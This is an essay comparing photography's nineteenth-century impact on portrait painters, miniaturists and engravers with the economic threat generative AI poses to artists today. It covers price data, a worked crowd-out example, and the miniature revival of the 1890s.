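# Photography, painting and the value of AI-generated creative work

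## What does the comparison with photography claim?

Photography reached the public in 1839, when the French painter and showman Louis Daguerre revealed a way to fix a camera's image on a metal plate. Until then, anyone who wanted a realistic picture of a face or a place had to draw it or pay someone who could. Within a generation, photographers had taken over most of the trade in ordinary likenesses. People kept painting, and the late nineteenth century brought Impressionism and the beginnings of modern art. Since about 2022, illustrators, photographers and writers have had to compete with cheap, widely used software that makes pictures and prose on request. People on several sides of the argument over this software use the history of photography to predict what will happen next.

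Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large collections of existing pictures or text and uses them to produce new work in response to a written request. *The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image Generation* (Oppenlaender, 2024) explains that many image systems learn by adding noise to pictures and then reversing the process, which lets them turn random noise into a new picture.

### The comparison as people make it now

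In *Someday we will all be artists*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago's business school, presents the hopeful version of the comparison. He argues that before 1839, people judged painters largely by how faithfully they could copy the visible world, a skill that took years to acquire. The camera could do this in minutes. Imas grants that many portrait painters lost their livelihoods, but he thinks painting then entered perhaps its most inventive period, because artists turned to what a camera couldn't do. He expects AI, like the camera, to make some kinds of work obsolete and give artists new materials without replacing the artists themselves.

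Imas also assumes that people who care about art want a relationship with the person who made it. When he discovered a band he liked, he began almost at once to read everything he could find about its members, and the more he learned, the better he liked the songs. As machines make other goods cheap, he expects richer buyers to spend more on things whose maker matters to them. He reads the history of painting as evidence for this view. Paintings kept their appeal after likenesses became cheap, so he concludes that likeness can't have been what people valued in them. That inference seems fair for the people who went on buying paintings, but it leaves out the sitters who went to a photographer instead, who very probably wanted only a likeness.

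Anny Shaw, writing for Art Basel in July 2026, tells the same story about painting but does not extend it to AI. She writes that photography changed how artists represented the world, while AI presents "a much more fundamental challenge" because people can no longer regard making images, and perhaps original ideas, as something only humans do. She still thinks AI is unlikely to replace artists entirely. The art market has long valued scarcity, authorship and reputation, and she expects buyers to value them more as AI-generated images become more common. She worries that the money will go to a few technology companies and a handful of famous artists, with little left for anyone else.

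A reader who replied to Imas reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. The reader argued that photography automated representation, whereas AI also automates drafting, iteration, style and technical fluency. If anyone can execute at a high level, skill no longer distinguishes good artists from mediocre ones, and recognition goes to those whose names people already trust. More people would make art, but fewer would make a career of it. Imas and his critics therefore agree more than they appear to, since they all expect well-known human artists to do well. They disagree about what will happen to less well-known artists.

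Some writers use photography to warn about culture, not incomes. In *Walter Benjamin Warned Us About AI*, Curl (2026) draws on the German philosopher Walter Benjamin, who worried in 1931 about photographs that soothe their viewers when they should make them think. That is a serious complaint, but a picture's effect on its viewers doesn't determine its effect on its maker's income.

The best-known history of the comparison is *Can Computers Create Art?* (Hertzmann, 2018), by a computer scientist at Adobe, which makes image-editing software. It begins with the pictures that photographs displaced. Oil portraits had belonged to the rich, and people with less money had made do with silhouettes cut from black paper until Daguerre's process gave them realistic portraits. By 1850 tourists in Rome were buying daguerreotypes of the ruins instead of etchings and lithographs. Painters began to ask what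 was left for them to do, and Hertzmann follows their answers through Whistler's misty night scenes, the Impressionists, Munch and Van Gogh. Photography was accepted as an art only after decades of dispute, which Hertzmann considers settled by a 1910 exhibition at a museum in Buffalo, New York. He predicts "the same trajectory" wherever people now quarrel over AI as an artist's tool.

Hertzmann writes that photography displaced older techniques that had served "non-artistic functions", such as the social function of the portrait. Classifying this work as non-artistic makes it seem that photography did hardly any harm to art, but portraitists in 1850 earned their living from that work.

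The timing also complicates the comparison. Imas places the dazzling realism of the Pre-Raphaelites before the camera, but Hertzmann's example of it, Millais's *Ophelia*, dates from 1851, twelve years after Daguerre's announcement. The Whistler night scene that Hertzmann contrasts with it dates from about 1872 to 1875, and the Van Gogh letter he quotes from around 1888. Painters did not drop realism when the camera appeared. Hertzmann's explanation is that cameras improved slowly and realistic photographs became commonplace only toward the end of the century. Even so, a portrait painter who was forty in 1845 would have been close to seventy when Whistler painted that picture, so the people who flourished in the 1870s and 1880s were mostly not those who had lost their sitters. The causal link is also a matter of judgment, since Hertzmann says only that photography was "likely" one of the major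 catalysts of modern art.

### Four inventions over fifty years

People speak of photography as one event, but it arrived in stages, and each stage removed a different cost.

Members of the French Academy of Sciences saw Daguerre's pictures on January 7, 1839, and the astronomer François Arago publicly explained the process on August 19. The curator Malcolm Daniel, in the Met's *Daguerre (1787–1851) and the Invention of Photography*, describes each daguerreotype as a one-of-a-kind image on a polished sheet of silver-plated copper. The French state had bought the rights in exchange for a pension, and it gave the process away. Newhall (1990), in *Eighteen Thirty-Nine*, counted twenty-one editions of Daguerre's instruction manual in six countries within four months.

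In England, the scientist William Henry Fox Talbot had been working on his own paper process, and the news from Paris pushed him to present it to the Royal Society in January and February 1839. According to the Met's *William Henry Fox Talbot (1800–1877) and the Invention of Photography*, he found a much faster version in September 1840 and patented it the following February as the calotype. It produced a paper negative from which a photographer could print many positives, so a photograph no longer had to be a single object. The Met's *Impressed by Light* points out that nearly all later photography worked on the same principle.

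The carte de visite turned copying into a mass trade. In 1854 the Parisian photographer André-Adolphe-Eugène Disdéri patented this small paper portrait, mounted on card about the size of a visiting card. The National Science and Media Museum's *Introduction to the carte de visite* explains that he took several portraits on one plate, usually four or eight, so that a studio could print them all at once. According to the Los Angeles County Museum of Art, the format took four or five years after the patent to spread beyond wealthy and avant-garde customers. In Britain it became a craze after 1860, when John Mayall published his portraits of Queen Victoria's family and people began to fill albums with relatives and celebrities.

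The last development was a camera that didn't require a trained photographer. George Eastman's Kodak of 1888 was a box holding film for a hundred exposures. The owner pressed the button, then posted the whole camera to the factory, which reloaded and returned it while developing the pictures. Mia Fineman, in the Met's *Kodak and the Rise of Amateur Photography*, cites a journal's estimate that amateurs owned more than 1.5 million roll-film cameras by 1898.

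The phrase "when photography arrived" could refer to a unique plate made by a skilled operator, a sheet of eight small portraits, or a snapshot taken by the customer's own child. These competed with different things, and the snapshot competed with professional photographers as well as with anyone who still painted.

### "Painting is dead"

Accounts of the comparison often open with Paul Delaroche, one of the most fashionable French painters of the 1830s, who is supposed to have exclaimed "From today, painting is dead!" when he first saw a daguerreotype. Hertzmann opens his history with the line and presents it as fact, and Oppenlaender repeats it from Hertzmann. Imas mentions that the quotation is disputed, and the historians who dispute it have good reasons.

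The Hungarian art historian Zsuzsa Farkas, in *Mostantól a festészet halott* ("From now on painting is dead"), traces the sentence to a book on the marvels of photography that the French writer Gaston Tissandier published in 1874. That was thirty-five years after the event and eighteen after Delaroche's death. In Tissandier's version, Delaroche snatches a plate out of Daguerre's hands and shows it to everyone, shouting. The photographic historian Helmut Gernsheim revived the story in 1955 and added that Delaroche had spoken "hysterically".

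Delaroche's modern biographer, Bann (2001), rejects it. In *Photographie et reproduction gravée*, Bann argues that the painter had seen daguerreotypes long before August 1839, when Tissandier sets the scene, and probably in late 1838. At the Academy's meeting in January 1839, the scientist Jean-Baptiste Biot said he had gone to see Daguerre's pictures with Delaroche. A newspaper quoted Biot as saying that Delaroche shared the academicians' admiration and thought the images would teach artists a great deal about how light falls. Arago then asked Delaroche for a written opinion to help win support for the invention. In it, Newhall records, Delaroche called the discovery "an immense service rendered to art".

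Farkas fairly cautions that the lack of an early source doesn't prove Delaroche never said it. But Delaroche would have had to reverse, in a single outburst, a view he had expressed both in conversation and in writing. Photo Museum Ireland's *From today, painting is dead* notes that he also kept painting until he died in 1856.

The economic argument depends little on the remark. But the remark affects how the argument is received, because it lets people compare anyone who now fears for artists' incomes to a foolish expert who wrongly predicted ruin. Henri Le Secq, who trained in Delaroche's studio and became a photographer, is a better source. In 1863, in a passage that Hertzmann quotes, he wrote that photography had harmed painting and had "killed portraiture especially, once the livelihood of the artist". He was describing the loss of a trade, which is much easier to check than the death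 of an art.

### What the buyer wants from a picture

Whether a machine's picture can replace a handmade one depends on why the buyer wants a picture. Buyers have at least five reasons, and a machine's picture may satisfy only some of them.

Most customers of the early photography studios wanted a likeness of someone, such as a husband, a son leaving for war, or an infant on her deathbed. Daniel writes in the Met's *The Daguerreian Age in France* that the portraits tended to be uninspired and look alike, with formulaic poses, but that most clients hardly minded because they cared more about accuracy than art. For making a likeness, a camera was both more accurate and quicker than a painter.

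Other people bought pictures for information. Someone who had never been to Rome bought a print to find out what the ruins looked like, and someone who would never see a famous painting bought an engraving of it. Engravings lacked color and shrank the original, but *Graphic versus Photographic in the Nineteenth-Century Reproduction* (1986) identifies the copyist's unpredictable changes as a worse fault. Viewers could allow for missing color or a reduced scale, particularly if they knew other pictures in the same style, but not for changes they couldn't predict. A photograph of a street, by contrast, contained facts that nobody had chosen to put in. When the American painter and inventor Samuel Morse examined one of Daguerre's views of a Paris boulevard in 1839, he could just make out lines of lettering on a distant sign, and through a strong lens he could read every letter.

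Generated pictures do badly on this test. As Oppenlaender points out, no written request can specify every detail of a scene, so the system supplies the rest. A generated picture of a boulevard may well include a sign, perhaps even a legible one, that nobody ever hung. For a buyer who wants to know what a particular place looks like, a generated picture has the same defect as the old engraving, to a greater degree.

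Decoration is probably where a generated image comes closest to replacing human work. Frank (2021), in *The Work of Art in an Age of Mechanical Generation*, discusses the kind of art a client passes on the way to a law firm's conference room. This art has to please the eye and suggest good taste, and it can do both without portraying a real person, recording a fact or having an author. Frank describes a 2017 study in which members of the public misjudged the origin of machine-made artworks at least 75 percent of the time, and many of them preferred the machine's work. The systems that made those works were far cruder than today's.

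A painting is also a unique physical object with its own history, as a daguerreotype was. In *The Art of Mess in the AI Era*, Millman (2026) describes what a close look at a canvas may reveal, such as a figure the painter moved several inches to the left, a smudged fingerprint, a repair, or a former owner's name on the back. She suggests that these marks, once incidental, may become part of a work's value now that images take no visible effort to make. Millman is a critic and has no sales figures to support this prediction, but it fits a familiar fact that Imas also uses: a flawless copy of the *Mona Lisa* does not lower the price of the original.

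The remaining reason is the maker. Frank observes that if Rembrandt's portraits were valuable only as portraits, it would not matter who painted them. Yet when experts decide that a picture isn't by Rembrandt, he says, its value falls by five orders of magnitude, even though the picture hasn't changed. Taken literally, that would turn a $50 million painting into a $500 one. Frank names no sale, and the figure is best read as emphasis, but there is little doubt that the value falls. Makers might matter so much because art is, in Hertzmann's view, a social act between people. He compares crediting a computer with art to buying a present for a coffeemaker.

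Suspicion of pictures without a maker is as old as photography. According to *Trompe l'oeil*, an essay on the early debates, the lack of an artist's touch was the first serious point of contention between art and photography in France in 1839. Photographers eventually persuaded museums and collectors that they were authors too, but it took them most of a lifetime.

One purchase can serve several of these purposes. A family that commissioned a portrait miniature, a small painting to keep or give away, got a likeness, a precious object and the work of a known artist for one price. The camera offered only the likeness, for much less, and many families found that the likeness was what they had been paying for. Because the mix of purposes varies between purchases, examples settle little in the present argument. To show that human work will keep its value, Imas cites a Taylor Swift concert and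 the *Mona Lisa*, where the value lies almost entirely in the maker or the object. An illustrator who supplies pictures for brochures sells mostly decoration and information, often unsigned, so Imas's examples don't show whether that work will keep its value, even if he is entirely right about them.

### A worked example

*Willingness to pay* is the highest price at which a person would still buy a thing. A *substitute* is a good that people buy in place of another, so a fall in its price reduces demand for the other. When a cheap machine-made product appears, some of its customers would otherwise have bought the handmade one. The resulting fall in human sales or production is *crowd-out*. Other customers would otherwise have bought nothing, and the growth in total sales they bring is *market expansion*. Daniel describes such customers when he writes of the millions who sat for a daguerreotype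 and would never have dreamed of commissioning a painted portrait.

Crowd-out and market expansion can happen together, and simple arithmetic shows how. The numbers that follow are an illustration and describe no actual market.

In a hypothetical market of 100 people, each person buys at most one portrait. Their taste for portraits, *t*, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A handmade portrait is worth *t* to each person and costs 0.60, so only the 40 people with a taste above 0.60 buy one.

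Now a machine portrait goes on sale at 0.05. It is worth *qt*, where *q* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good a substitute it is. Each person compares what is left after paying, *t* − 0.60 for the handmade portrait and *qt* − 0.05 for the machine's, and takes the larger, or buys nothing if both are negative. The handmade portrait wins only for people with

*t* > (0.60 − 0.05) / (1 − *q*)

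Suppose first that *q* is 0.3, so that everyone considers the machine portrait less than a third as good as the handmade one. The 21 people whose taste is above 0.55/0.7, or about 0.79, still buy the handmade portrait, and another 62 buy the machine one. For someone with a taste of 0.7, the handmade portrait is worth 0.70 and leaves her 0.10 better off. The machine portrait is worth only 0.21 to her but leaves her 0.16 better off, so she switches to it even though she thinks it is much worse.

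Of the 62 machine customers, 19 used to buy handmade portraits and 43 used to buy nothing. The number of portraits sold has more than doubled, from 40 to 83, but total spending has fallen by a third, from 24 to about 16. Painters receive roughly 13 of that, so their earnings have fallen by nearly half. Whether the market has grown or shrunk therefore depends on whether one counts portraits or painters' earnings.

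If *q* rises to 0.5, the dividing line moves to 1.1, which is higher than any buyer's taste, so nobody buys a handmade portrait at 0.60 and 90 people buy a machine-made one. The painters already lose their last customer when *q* reaches 0.45, even though every buyer still thinks the machine's portrait is less than half as good as a painter's. The painters could cut their price, but to keep their original 40 customers at *q* = 0.5 they would have to charge 0.35, which might not be enough to live on.

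Suppose instead that *q* stays at 0.3 and cheap portraits make people value handmade ones a fifth more, so a handmade portrait is worth 1.2*t*. The dividing line becomes 0.55/(1.2 − 0.3), or about 0.61, and 39 people buy handmade. The painters regain nearly all their customers at the old price, and the market is twice its former size.

| Case | Buy handmade | Buy from the machine | Buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
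| No machine | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Machine, *q* = 0.3 | 21 | 62 | 17 |
| Machine, *q* = 0.5 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Machine, *q* = 0.3, handmade worth 1.2*t* | 39 | 44 | 17 |

The premium protects painters only to the extent that it exceeds improvements in the machine. With the same premium and *q* at 0.5, the number of buyers of handmade work falls back to 21.

The example leaves out a good deal. Real buyers don't share one value of *q*. It is close to zero for a person who wants a Rembrandt because Rembrandt painted it, and it may be close to one for a law firm decorating a corridor. *q* also changes over time, as it did over fifty years of better cameras, and some painters bought cameras and became photographers. But the hopeful and gloomy accounts of photography differ mainly in what numbers would go into the example, and evidence can help estimate them. It can help show how close a substitute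 the machine's work is for the buyer's purpose, how many people buy who bought nothing before, and whether handmade work gains a premium once the machine's work is everywhere.

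## What happened to the price and number of portraits?

Cheap portraits were sold before the camera existed. Gisèle Freund's *La fotografía como documento social* (2017; original edition 1974) describes a Paris trade in them that began in the 1780s. The engraver Gilles-Louis Chrétien built the physionotrace, which let an operator follow a sitter's profile through an eyepiece while linked rods copied the outline. The operator then engraved the outline on a metal plate. In 1788 one of Chrétien's rivals advertised small portraits at three livres each, with a minimum order of two. Profiles with hair and clothes added cost six livres, and coloured ones twelve. A Paris labourer earned roughly one and a quarter livres a day, so the smallest order cost about five days' pay. Plain silhouettes were also cheap, but Freund doesn't give a price for them.

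Painted portraits are harder to price. Hertzmann treats them as a luxury of the rich, but Freund describes miniaturists who lived by selling 30 to 50 portraits a year to the middle classes at moderate prices. An 1859 article in Charles Dickens's magazine *All the Year Round*, available from Dickens Journals Online, describes three grades of London portraitist from before photography: oil painters in Soho and Fitzroy Square, fashionable miniaturists who worked on ivory, and modest practitioners on second floors who made cheaper pictures in the same style. It doesn't give their prices. Searches found no continuous series of painted-portrait prices between 1830 and 1880 and no dated price for an ordinary oil portrait, so any figure for the top of the scale is an estimate.

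### From a guinea to sixpence

On 31 December 1842, the photographer Antoine Claudet advertised a single daguerreotype portrait in London for one guinea (21 shillings). Victorian London's *Photography and Optical* reprints the notice. A building labourer in London earned about three shillings a day around the middle of the century, so the portrait cost about a week's pay. Another studio's undated advertisement, in Bromley House's *A Faithful Likeness Appendix Part B* (2022), offered portraits from 10 shillings to £5 (100 shillings). Prices varied tenfold at that studio alone, so a single figure for the price of an early photograph would be misleading.

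Some of that price came from a monopoly. The French state had given Daguerre's process away, but it was patented in England, and in June 1841 a London studio owner named Richard Beard bought the rights for £800. According to Photography Project's *richard beard in his studio*, he was selling portraits at an 85 percent profit. If that means 85 percent of the price, a one-guinea portrait cost little more than three shillings to make. Beard also raised his output by running two cameras at once, according to On This Date in Photography's *February 4* (2018), which cites an engraving of his studio. Prices therefore had plenty of room to fall once others could enter the trade.

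The number of photographers in London rose quickly. In her 1857 essay *Photography*, the critic Elizabeth Eastlake counted one in the London directory for 1842, seven for 1852, 66 for 1855 and 147 for 1857. She attributed the jump in 1855 to the end of the patent and the influence of the new Photographic Society. Her early counts are certainly too low. She wrote that Beard alone supplied London until 1847, but by then Claudet had been advertising there for nearly five years. She also left out the "legion of petty dabblers" along the main streets, who took portraits for a shilling. In 1859, *All the Year Round* gave the lowest price as sixpence, which was half a shilling and a sixth of a labourer's daily pay.

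Sixpence was one forty-second of the guinea Claudet had charged seventeen years earlier, but the two pictures were hardly the same product. The magazine's writer called the sixpenny ones "abominable in quality". Customers evidently knew the risk, because in 1857 a couple named Timms, with a studio in south London, were telling people not to pay until they were satisfied. Decent cheap pictures were available in America, where studios with working-class customers sold daguerreotypes for 50 cents, about half a day's pay.

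### The Marseille figures

Writers on photography often repeat figures for Marseille from Freund, who was quoting a paper Léon Vidal gave to the city's statistical society in November 1868. Around 1850, Vidal wrote, Marseille had four or five miniature painters. Barely two of them had any reputation, and they made about 50 portraits a year and earned just enough to live on. A few years later the city had 40 to 50 photographers, most of them portraitists, who each made 1,000 to 1,200 plates a year and sold them at 15 francs apiece. Vidal put a photographer's income at 18,000 francs and the whole trade's at nearly a million.

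In the English translation, which appears in The Charnel-House's *The golden age of bourgeois portraiture before the rise of photography* (2015), Vidal's figures read as Freund's own statement, and his ranges have become "nearly fifty" photographers and an average of twelve hundred pictures. Vidal's 18,000 francs was the top of his range for a photographer's takings, before paying for plates, rent and help. His lower figures give 600,000 francs for the whole trade and his higher ones 900,000. He was using round numbers and looking back over more than a decade, and Freund quotes no explanation of how he got them. The figures are best treated as a contemporary's estimate, good enough to show a very large change but not to measure it closely.

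Freund herself adds that a photograph cost a tenth as much as a painted portrait. At Vidal's price of 15 francs for a photograph, the painting would have cost 150. That is hard to reconcile with miniaturists barely getting by, since 50 portraits a year at 150 francs each would have brought in 7,500 francs, when a labourer on three francs a day earned about 900 a year. If "just enough to live on" meant something like 2,000 francs a year, a miniature sold for about 40, less than three times the price of a photograph. The 150 francs may be closer to the price of an oil painting. On this reading, the early photographer's advantage over the miniaturist was more in speed than in price, because he could make at least twenty times as many portraits a year.

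Total spending on portraits also seems to have risen. Even at 150 francs a portrait, five miniaturists selling 50 each would have taken 37,500 francs in total, while the photographers took at least 600,000. Unless the city's other portrait painters had been earning more than half a million francs, cheap portraits brought in far more money than expensive ones had. Spending fell in the previous section's worked example, but Marseille had a much larger pool of people who had never bought a painted portrait.

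### How the carte de visite cut the cost

A daguerreotypist who wanted twelve portraits of one sitter had to make twelve plates. The first step away from this was the glass negative, which Frederick Scott Archer introduced in 1851. According to the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *The Rise of Paper Photography in 1850s France*, glass negatives gave prints nearly as sharp as daguerreotypes, needed much shorter exposures than paper negatives, and had almost entirely replaced the daguerreotype by 1860. But the photographer had to coat, expose and develop the glass within about ten minutes, while it was still wet, so every negative took skilled labour, whatever the size of the picture.

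Disdéri's method spread that labour over more pictures. His camera had four lenses and a plate holder that slid sideways, so the operator could fill one part of the plate with small portraits, slide the plate along, and fill the rest. His patent specified ten exposures, though there is no evidence that anyone managed more than eight. An assistant then pressed the developed negative against light-sensitive paper under glass and left it in the light to print a sheet of eight portraits at their final size. Cutting up the sheet and pasting each portrait onto a card required no knowledge of photography, so a studio could give that job to cheaper, unskilled workers.

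A dozen cards therefore took one prepared plate and two sheets of paper, with four cards left over. The studio kept the negative, so it could print more cards for the customer's relatives without another sitting.

The carte de visite lowered the price of each picture much more than the price of a visit to the studio. Disdéri charged 20 francs for twelve, at a time when a single print had cost 50 to 100 francs. Each portrait therefore cost about 1.67 francs, between a thirtieth and a sixtieth of the old price. Some of the saving reflects the smaller print, which measured only about 5.5 by 9 centimetres. But the customer paid for the dozen, and 20 francs was nearly a week's wages for a labourer and more than Vidal's photographers had charged for one plate.

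| Place and date | Likeness | Price | Days of a labourer's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1788 | Two small physionotrace portraits | 6 livres | 5 |
| Paris, 1788 | One coloured profile | 12 livres | 10 |
| France, about 1850 | Painted portrait, from Freund's ratio | 150 francs | 50 |
| Marseille, about 1850 | Miniature, inferred from Vidal | 40 francs | 13 |
| London, 1842 | Daguerreotype | 21 shillings | 7 |
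| Marseille, 1850s | Photographic portrait | 15 francs | 5 |
| United States, 1840s–1850s | Cheap daguerreotype | 50 cents | ½ |
| London, 1857 | Street photographer's portrait | 1 shilling | ⅓ |
| London, 1859 | Cheapest portrait | 6 pence | ⅙ |
| Paris, about 1860 | Twelve cartes de visite | 20 francs | 7 (just over ½ each) |

The last column is based on approximate wages, and skilled workers earned a good deal more than labourers. The figures are still accurate enough to show that a London labourer would have had to work a week to buy a photograph in 1842, but less than two hours in 1859.

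A German visitor reported that Disdéri's studio sold 3,000 to 4,000 francs' worth of portraits a day. If these were all cartes at the standard price, the studio sold roughly 1,800 to 2,400 cards a day, more pictures than one of Vidal's photographers made in a year. The true number was probably lower, because a fashionable studio also sold more expensive items. Nadar, the best known of Disdéri's Paris rivals, later wrote that the carte had meant disaster, and that photographers had to follow the fashion or give up.

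Disdéri couldn't keep the profits from his method because any competent studio could copy it, and most of the saving seems to have gone to customers. By about 1865 more than seventy studios were working in Madrid, and competition among them steadily pushed down the price of a carte. Disdéri is said to have died penniless in 1889.

### Who the new customers were

In Freund's account, the first people in France to sit for photographs were industrialists, bankers, politicians and writers, followed by shopkeepers, watchmakers, hatters and junior officials. She notes that only 300,000 of the country's 35 million people could vote. Because voting rights depended on property, that figure roughly indicates how few were rich. In England the market reached further down the social scale. Eastlake wrote of shilling portraits for "our lowest servants" and of photographic vans that toured villages too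 poor to support a studio. *All the Year Round* reported that the cheapest London studios did their best business on Sundays, when most working people had the day off.

The Marseille figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the growth came from people who had never owned a portrait. Five miniaturists painting 50 portraits a year would have made 7,500 in thirty years. Even if each portrait belonged to a different person, and all of those people were still alive and went to a photographer every year, they would account for less than a fifth of the 40,000 plates that Vidal's lower figures imply. If the miniature trade had been twice as large before photography, the share would be just under two-fifths. So at least three-fifths of the plates, and more likely over four-fifths, went to people who had never had a miniature painted. The estimate leaves out oil portraits, which were probably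 few, and silhouettes, which may not have been. If silhouettes count as portraits, the proportion of first-time owners was lower, but Vidal's account doesn't show by how much.

The growth extended beyond large European cities. Purple Motes' *rapid rise of commercial photography* (2008) reports that the 1860 United States census counted 3,154 daguerreotypists and photographers, slightly more than the country's 2,994 editors and five times its 627 authors and reporters. If each of them took 1,000 portraits a year, as Vidal's slower photographers did, Americans were buying more than three million a year, or about one for every ten people.

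Once the carte arrived, the number of pictures was no longer a good measure of the number of customers. Charles Darwin exchanged 132 photographic portraits in his letters, and Dutch naturalists sent him an album of 217 more. People also bought pictures of strangers. Mayall's royal series of 1860 contained 32 portraits, including some of the family's friends. In *The Commodification of the Celebrity Portrait*, based on her own collection of more than a thousand such cards, Lamb (2019) concludes that studios aimed them at a broad middle-class public and adapted them as collectors' interests changed.

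Complete sales records for these cards are lacking, but the fees paid to famous sitters suggest how many were sold. Photographers paid between 25 and 1,000 dollars for the right to publish a portrait, or else a royalty on each copy. If a studio cleared ten cents a card, it would have had to sell 10,000 to recover the highest fee. Almost all of these sales expanded the market rather than taking work from portrait painters, since nobody who bought a picture of Queen Victoria for an album would otherwise have commissioned a painting of her.

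### Likenesses and portraits

Eastlake thought photography had revealed two groups of customers whom painters had always served together. She wrote that portraits were facts wanted by many people who "know and care nothing about their value as works of art". The camera could satisfy those people completely, but it did much less for anyone who wanted a flattering portrait.

Eastlake explained that the chemicals of the 1850s responded strongly to blue and weakly to red and yellow, so blue eyes came out colourless, a rosy cheek became a dark stain, and golden hair looked dyed. Every button was sharp, while the face looked comparatively unfinished. Fair young women fared worst, while the strong shadows might even improve a bearded older man. Painters, by contrast, had flattered their sitters. Freund quotes a German art historian's remark that eighteenth-century French portraitists made even a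 shopkeeper look a little like a prince.

Colour, flattery and size were therefore reasons to keep paying for handwork, but the leading studios soon sold them too. By 1857 they were employing artists at a pound a day, nearly seven times a labourer's wage, to colour and finish photographs, some printed on ivory like a miniature. Eastlake thought these coloured portraits were better than what many of the weaker miniaturists had produced alone, but she scorned life-size enlargements, which she found flat and empty. Five years later, Claudet exhibited life-size portraits enlarged from carte negatives at the London international exhibition, where they were praised as magnificent.

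In the 1870s, the carte de visite lost customers both to tintypes, which were cheaper, and to the cabinet card, whose mount was nearly three times as large. Some people evidently wanted to pay less, and others would pay for a bigger picture now that small ones were common.

Status was harder for a photography studio to supply. Fine Books & Collections' *Creative Destruction and the Photography Revolution* points out that for centuries a portrait had been a mark of status because so few people could have one. After 1860 a clerk could put his own card in an album beside the Queen's, in the same format and on the same kind of mount. A family that wanted its portrait to set it apart needed one the clerk couldn't afford, such as a large oil painting by a known artist. Such families may have paid more for a painting than their parents had, which would be the premium on handmade work in the worked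 example, but we can't tell without a series of painters' prices.

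## Did painters and engravers lose their living?

Most people who sat for cheap photographs had never paid a painter, so the boom in portraits doesn't by itself show that painters lost work. Miniaturists certainly did, and most of their trade had gone by the 1860s. The engravers who copied paintings for the print shops had two of their best decades after 1839, but had lost nearly all their work by 1900. The best-known painters of full-size portraits did well, but there is very little evidence about the rest.

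### The miniaturists

The Royal Academy's annual exhibition in London included more than 300 miniatures in 1830 and only 33 in 1870. Lester, in *The Renaissance of Miniature Painting*, writes that miniatures had become rare there by the late 1850s, while Quennell (1982), in *The English Miniature*, thinks they kept their popular appeal until the 1860s. The earlier date for the decline fits better with the growth of photography in London, where photographic portraits were already on sale for a shilling in 1857.

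For 1838, the year before Daguerre's announcement, Quennell also gives a count of over 200 miniatures by about thirty artists. If the two early counts cover the same kinds of work, the number had fallen by about a third before anyone could buy a photograph. A shortage of wall space could have caused the same drop, so this is only weak evidence that photography wasn't responsible for the whole decline.

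Photographers could easily replace the miniature. Like a miniature, a daguerreotype was small, one of a kind and precious-looking, and customers kept both in the same sorts of cases and lockets. The gap in speed between photographers and painters could be even wider than in Marseille. According to a collector's essay, *Miniatures and the Photograph* (2007), the Baltimore photographer Henry Pollock said he made 5,500 portraits a year, while few miniaturists could paint more than 100.

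The painter Alfred Tidey recalled that in about 1845 photography was threatening to "annihilate" his art. He had shown a miniature of a boy with white mice to the elderly poet and banker Samuel Rogers, who declared it better than Murillo and urged him to paint more like it. Tidey didn't have the courage to tell him that nobody had offered to buy it. He blamed photography for the lack of offers. But the picture was an imagined scene, which buyers could hardly have got from a daguerreotypist instead, and Tidey went on working until 1881.

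His dates come from Orams and Simkin's *Portraiture in Sussex*, which lists 69 miniature painters connected with that English county, usually with the years they worked. Of these, 63 first appear between 1820 and 1914, and the dates of their first appearance give a rough idea of how many people were entering the trade.

| First recorded at work | Miniature painters | Known to be women |
|---|---|---|
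| 1820–1839 | 13 | 4 |
| 1840–1859 | 9 | 5 |
| 1860–1879 | 4 | 1 |
| 1880–1899 | 20 | 15 |
| 1900–1914 | 17 | 16 |

These are small numbers from one county, and some of the painters only passed through. Better record-keeping probably makes the rise after 1880 look larger than it was, but it can't explain the earlier fall. People kept taking up miniature painting in the 1840s and 1850s, then almost stopped once the carte de visite was widespread.

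Some of those already in the trade stayed in it. Of the 22 who first appear between 1820 and 1859, nine were still working as artists after 1860. Daniel Byrne, who had exhibited since 1836, was a miniature painter in the 1861 census and still advertised as one in Brighton around 1880, when he was in his sixties. A trade can shrink greatly in this way without ruining many painters, because much of the loss falls on people who never enter it.

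Some miniaturists tried to keep their customers by making their work look like photographs. *Miniatures and the Photograph* says that even the best of them did so, and gives the American John Henry Brown as an example. *The Beauchamp Miniatures at the Victoria and Albert Museum* complains that miniaturists had replaced painting as their ideal with the daguerreotype, and finally with the fashionable photograph. The imitation is understandable, since sitters had photographs at home to compare with the miniature. But it gave up most of what set the miniature apart, and left colour as the main reason to pay more.

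### The revival of the 1890s

In 1863 the South Kensington Museum, now the Victoria and Albert, held a large exhibition of miniatures, and its director said in print that he hoped it might revive the art. The revival didn't come until more than thirty years later. Artists founded the Society of Miniature Painters in May 1896, and it held its first exhibition that year in New Bond Street, London.

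By then many photographs had faded, and customers could see that painted portraits lasted better. The arts and crafts movement had also made handwork fashionable among people who disliked factory goods. In 1899 the journalist H. M. Tindall wrote that photography had at first displaced miniatures because people liked the novelty of an exact portrait, but that buyers no longer accepted a coloured photograph as a substitute for "a genuine miniature".

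Tindall was writing about the work of Arthur Esme Collings, who had much to gain from that opinion. Collings was a photographer who took up miniatures in about 1897 and published a booklet on their revival, then a second listing his prices. His London studio became the society's headquarters. An expert on miniatures believes that Collings painted at least one of his miniatures over a photograph. Other studios sent American photographs to Germany and France, where painters copied them onto ivory or porcelain. In 1903 a critic objected that some miniatures in a New York collection were copies of this kind and didn't count as art.

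The revival also did little for the people who had lost their trade. Anyone aged thirty in 1850 was in their seventies when the society opened. Of the 37 Sussex miniaturists who first appear after 1880, at least 31 were women, many of them born after the old trade had collapsed. An 1899 Sussex directory lists only one name, Collings, under "Miniature Painters". Most of the others may have exhibited and taken occasional commissions without running a business, but the directory isn't enough to confirm this.

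### Painters of full-size portraits

Le Secq complained in 1863, at the height of the craze for cartes de visite, that photography had killed portraiture as a livelihood. He had trained as a painter and presumably knew people who had lost sitters, but he was also a photographer, which gave him some reason to think photography had prevailed.

The main challenge to his view comes from the Netherlands. Rooseboom (2006), in *De schaduw van de fotograaf* ("The Photographer's Shadow"), studied the income and standing of Dutch professional photographers between 1839 and 1889. He has also looked for painters whom photography harmed. PetaPixel's *If AI is Killing Photography, Does That Mean Photography Killed Painting?* (2022) summarises his findings, drawing on an article by Livia Gershon in *JSTOR Daily*.

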